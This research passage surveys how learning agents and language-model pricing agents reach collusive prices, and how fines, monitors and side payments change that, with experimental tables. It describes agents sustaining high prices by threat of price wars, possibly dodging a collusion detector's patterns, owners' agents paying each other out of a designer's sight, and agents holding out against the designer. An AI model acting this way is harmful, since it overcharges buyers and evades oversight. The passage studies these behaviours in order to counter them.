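Trained agents can also reach a stable outcome that the theory of no-regret learning would rule out. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms saw past prices but could not communicate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts with a temporary price war before gradually returning to high prices. This outcome is good for sellers but bad for buyers.

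In the standard two-firm version of this market, each unit costs 1 to supply. The Nash equilibrium price of the one-round game is about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. Each firm earns about 22.3 per round when both charge 1.47 and 33.7 when both charge 1.93. A firm whose rival charges 1.93 can earn 41.2 by cutting its own price to 1.66. Two no-regret learners therefore cannot both charge the monopoly price forever, because each would have regret of about 7.4 per round.

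The regret calculation takes the rival's prices as given, but a rival that punishes price cuts would respond. If it would return permanently to the competitive price, undercutting gains 7.4 once and costs 11.5 in every later round. A firm is then better off keeping its price high if it values profit in the next round at least 0.39 times as much as profit now. High prices can therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even though they are not an equilibrium of a single round.

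Later work disputes how easily this happens. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparent collusion comes from poor exploration instead of sophisticated threats. Q-learners also tend to need long training, and a competitor may be able to exploit them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when firms differ in patience, because the less patient firm has more reason to undercut. In the example above, one firm with a discount factor below 0.39 would break that arrangement.

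A regulator who knows only that firms use no-regret algorithms cannot conclude that prices will be competitive. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) describes research in which some classes of no-regret algorithm allow collusive prices and others exclude them.

In 2023, Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest tested a remedy in which a platform makes undercutting more profitable by giving sellers that cut their prices more exposure to buyers. In simulations with Q-learners, they found that such rules can help buyers, but that the platform may need to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. As with the taxes that depend on history, a rule based only on current prices may be too weak against agents with memory.

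### Language models in the same market

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave the pricing task to GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, each firm's agent received the market history and its own earlier notes, then set a price. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried, neither of which mentioned collusion. When they replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent raised its price. The threat of retaliation therefore appears to have helped keep prices up.

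*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three interventions against a control. The cautious prompt told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The exploratory prompt told them that lowering the price usually increases sales volume. The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds and how many of seven runs ended above the competitive price.

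| Intervention | Cautious prompt | Exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (7) | 1.40 (2) |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 (6) | 1.45 (4) |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 (3) | 1.43 (2) |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 (0) | 1.29 (0) |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.38 with the extra seller. The penalty grew with the amount and duration of overcharging. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not its formula, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. This supports the idea that payments can change the behavior of agents that have no beliefs about the designer. The penalty was small under the cautious prompt, averaging about 5% of profit over the last 50 rounds.

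The experiment is exploratory, with only seven runs per cell. The regulator needed to know the competitive and monopoly prices. In a real market, this requires good estimates of costs and demand. The extra seller lowered prices most, but partly through ordinary competition, and a regulator cannot always add a seller.

### Fines written as formal rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which the designer wrote the rules as a small automaton. Two firms choose how much to produce of each of two goods, and they can collude by taking one good each. A program checks their output for signs of collusion and moves an offender from "active" to "warning", then "fined", then "suspended". Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%, and firms can earn back good standing. Both firms see the notices.

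The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing against copies of themselves and against each other. The control condition had no rules, and another condition had only a ban on collusion in the prompt. Each condition had 90 runs.

| Condition | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
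| Automaton with fines | 1.82 | 6% |

The fines reduced collusion in all six pairings. The ban had little effect overall, and copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with each other under it. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of identical ones. This is consistent with the finding about patience, since models from different companies may be equally patient.

This is good evidence that enforced rules can work where instructions fail. But the program that imposed fines looked for the same patterns that the collusion score measures, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder. The 16% fall in their total profits doesn't rule this out, because part of the fall is the fines. The rules also remained expensive for the firms, with 427 fines in 90 runs, whereas a successful promise in the steering model would cost less and less as play went on.

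### Agents that ignore sanctions

Agents in other experiments responded much less to punishment. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, used Grok agents in a simulated town and found that blocking harmful actions, with a system they had helped design, worked, but that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that letting Qwen 2.5 agents pay to punish free-riders did not increase cooperation at any model size. The agents' contributions to a common pot stayed level or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions fall, and, unlike people, the agents did not defect in a final round that the experimenters had announced.

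A plausible explanation is that the pricing agents were told to maximise profit, so a fine counted directly against their goal. An agent in a simulated town follows a character description, and a sanction may have little to do with what that character wants. If so, a designer should check whether the agents pursue the quantity that the payments change. A strict shield avoids this problem by blocking the action, but only a designer with the power to block actions can use one.

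Another weakness of punishment by other agents is that it lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would rather leave punishing to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without, and found that reasoning models tended to free-ride.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms for encouraging cooperation, using six language models and four games where individual and group interests conflict. All the models defected when they played a game once with no added mechanism, as equilibrium theory predicts. Binding contracts and a mediator to whom agents could delegate their choice worked best. Repeating the game was much less effective when partners varied. The success of contracts matches the earlier results with reinforcement learners and suggests that capable models can respond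 to incentives when the rules are explicit.

### Owners who pay each other's agents

After a designer changes the agents' incentives, the agents' owners may change them again. Kolumbus and colleagues study owners who let their no-regret agents pay one another. Each owner first fixes a payment policy, which specifies what its agent pays the others after each joint action. The agents then play many rounds and learn from payoffs that include these payments. A game is *stable* if, whatever no-regret agents the owners use, no owner gains by introducing payments when nobody else does.

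The stag hunt is not stable, and this instability benefits both players. Suppose both agents have settled on Hare. Owner 1 promises agent 2 a payment of 0.8 whenever agent 2 plays Stag and agent 1 plays Hare. Agent 2 now earns 1 or 0.8 from Stag and 0.75 from Hare, so it learns to play Stag. Agent 1 then earns 1 from Stag and $0.75-0.8=-0.05$ from Hare. Both agents end up playing Stag, and the payments stop. One owner can therefore steer the agents in place of the designer, although each owner may wait for the other to bear the temporary cost.

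If the designer instead taxes Hare by more than 0.75, the resulting game is stable. The agents learn to play Stag and each earns 1, the highest payoff in the table, so neither owner can gain by paying for something else.

Competitive prices lack this protection. If firm 2 in the pricing example raises its price from 1.47 to 1.55, it loses about 0.5 per round, and firm 1 gains about 3.2 without changing its own price. Owner 1 can therefore pay firm 2 to raise its price and keep most of the gain. In general, when each of two agents has a dominant action, an owner gains by paying the other agent to switch whenever the switch raises the two agents' joint payoff, regardless of what buyers lose.

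Kolumbus and colleagues prove that auctions have the same weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder with the highest value can pay every rival a tiny amount to bid zero. To keep its own agent bidding the bidder's true value, it can also promise the rivals a large sum if the agent ever bids anything else. It never has to pay that sum. The rivals learn to bid zero, and the seller's revenue falls to zero.

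Suppose two learning agents bid in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and their owners value the item at 1 and 0.5. Without side payments, standard learning leads to a price of 0.5. The first owner does best by paying the second agent 0.25 whenever that agent bids zero. The owners' average earnings then rise from 0.5 and 0 to about 0.56 and 0.25, which leaves the seller at most 0.19. The proof covers mean-based learners. In simulations, learners behaved as the theory predicted over 100,000 auctions.

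Owners can also exploit the loophole in the two-provider game, where agents that pay each other can collect the 10 that the designer promised. Owner 1 only has to pay agent 2 slightly more than 1 to choose the fast provider, and agent 1 then nets almost $3+10-1=12$ per round instead of 6.

These results assume that owners can commit to payments and that the agents learn from them over a long period. Competition law generally forbids rivals from paying each other to charge higher prices, so a visible scheme would be risky. Kolumbus and colleagues worry that automated agents could make such payments outside the platform, where the designer may not see them.

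### Agents that anticipate the designer

An agent could also resist without paying anybody. Suppose the designer raises the payment for Stag until the hunters switch. A hunter that foresees this has a reason to keep playing Hare until the payment is high. The regret assumption excludes such a hunter in the long run, because the hunter turns down a profitable offer in every round it waits. But an owner who cares about total earnings might prefer this hunter to a no-regret learner.

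The danger depends on the designer's scheme. A fixed promise to lone stag hunters gives them no reason to wait, since the offer will be the same tomorrow. The adjustable bonus in Zhang and colleagues' simulated games works well with simple learners but could reward agents for staying away from the target. Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that the harder an optimiser exploits regularities in others' behaviour, the faster the others adapt and the regularities disappear. This applies to a designer that fits its payments closely to past behaviour.

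The experiments with language models provide little evidence about this risk. Garra's agents showed no sign of knowing that a penalty existed, so they had nothing to anticipate. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that their agents did not adapt even when the platform's operator cheated, but those agents had not been trained to exploit a platform. Agents trained over many runs to maximise their earnings from a designer might behave very differently.

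### An experiment that could settle the question

A useful experiment would measure both the agents' regret and the effect of steering. Most studies report whether behaviour improved, but not whether the agents met the condition under which the theory predicts improvement. In a stag hunt with known payoffs, the experimenter can calculate each agent's regret from the record of play.

The run must also be long enough to test the guarantees. The pricing experiments lasted 300 rounds. Over that many rounds, the general steering bound allows two agents with regret of $\sqrt T$ to be off target up to 68% of the time, so a failure would hardly count against the theory. In the running stag hunt example, with a promise of 1 to a lone stag hunter, each agent can play Hare in at most a fraction $8/\sqrt T$ of rounds, which is 10% after 6,400 rounds.

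The experiment could start pairs of capable language models at Hare and randomly assign them to one of four conditions: no intervention, a message announcing the promise alone, the message with real payments, or the payments alone. This would separate the effect of the words from that of the incentives, which the test of formal fines did not do. Half the agents should first train against the designer to maximise their total earnings, and some owners should be free to set payments between agents. The pricing game should be a second test because the designer's preferred outcome there conflicts with the agents' joint interest.

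If the trained agents' regret stays low and they move to Stag, the assumption is reasonable for agents like them. If they keep playing Hare to extract larger payments, their regret will grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the designer will need a guarantee that covers far-sighted agents. If steering succeeds in the stag hunt but owners' payments undo it in the pricing game, the designer will have to detect or prevent those payments, because better learning algorithms will not help.
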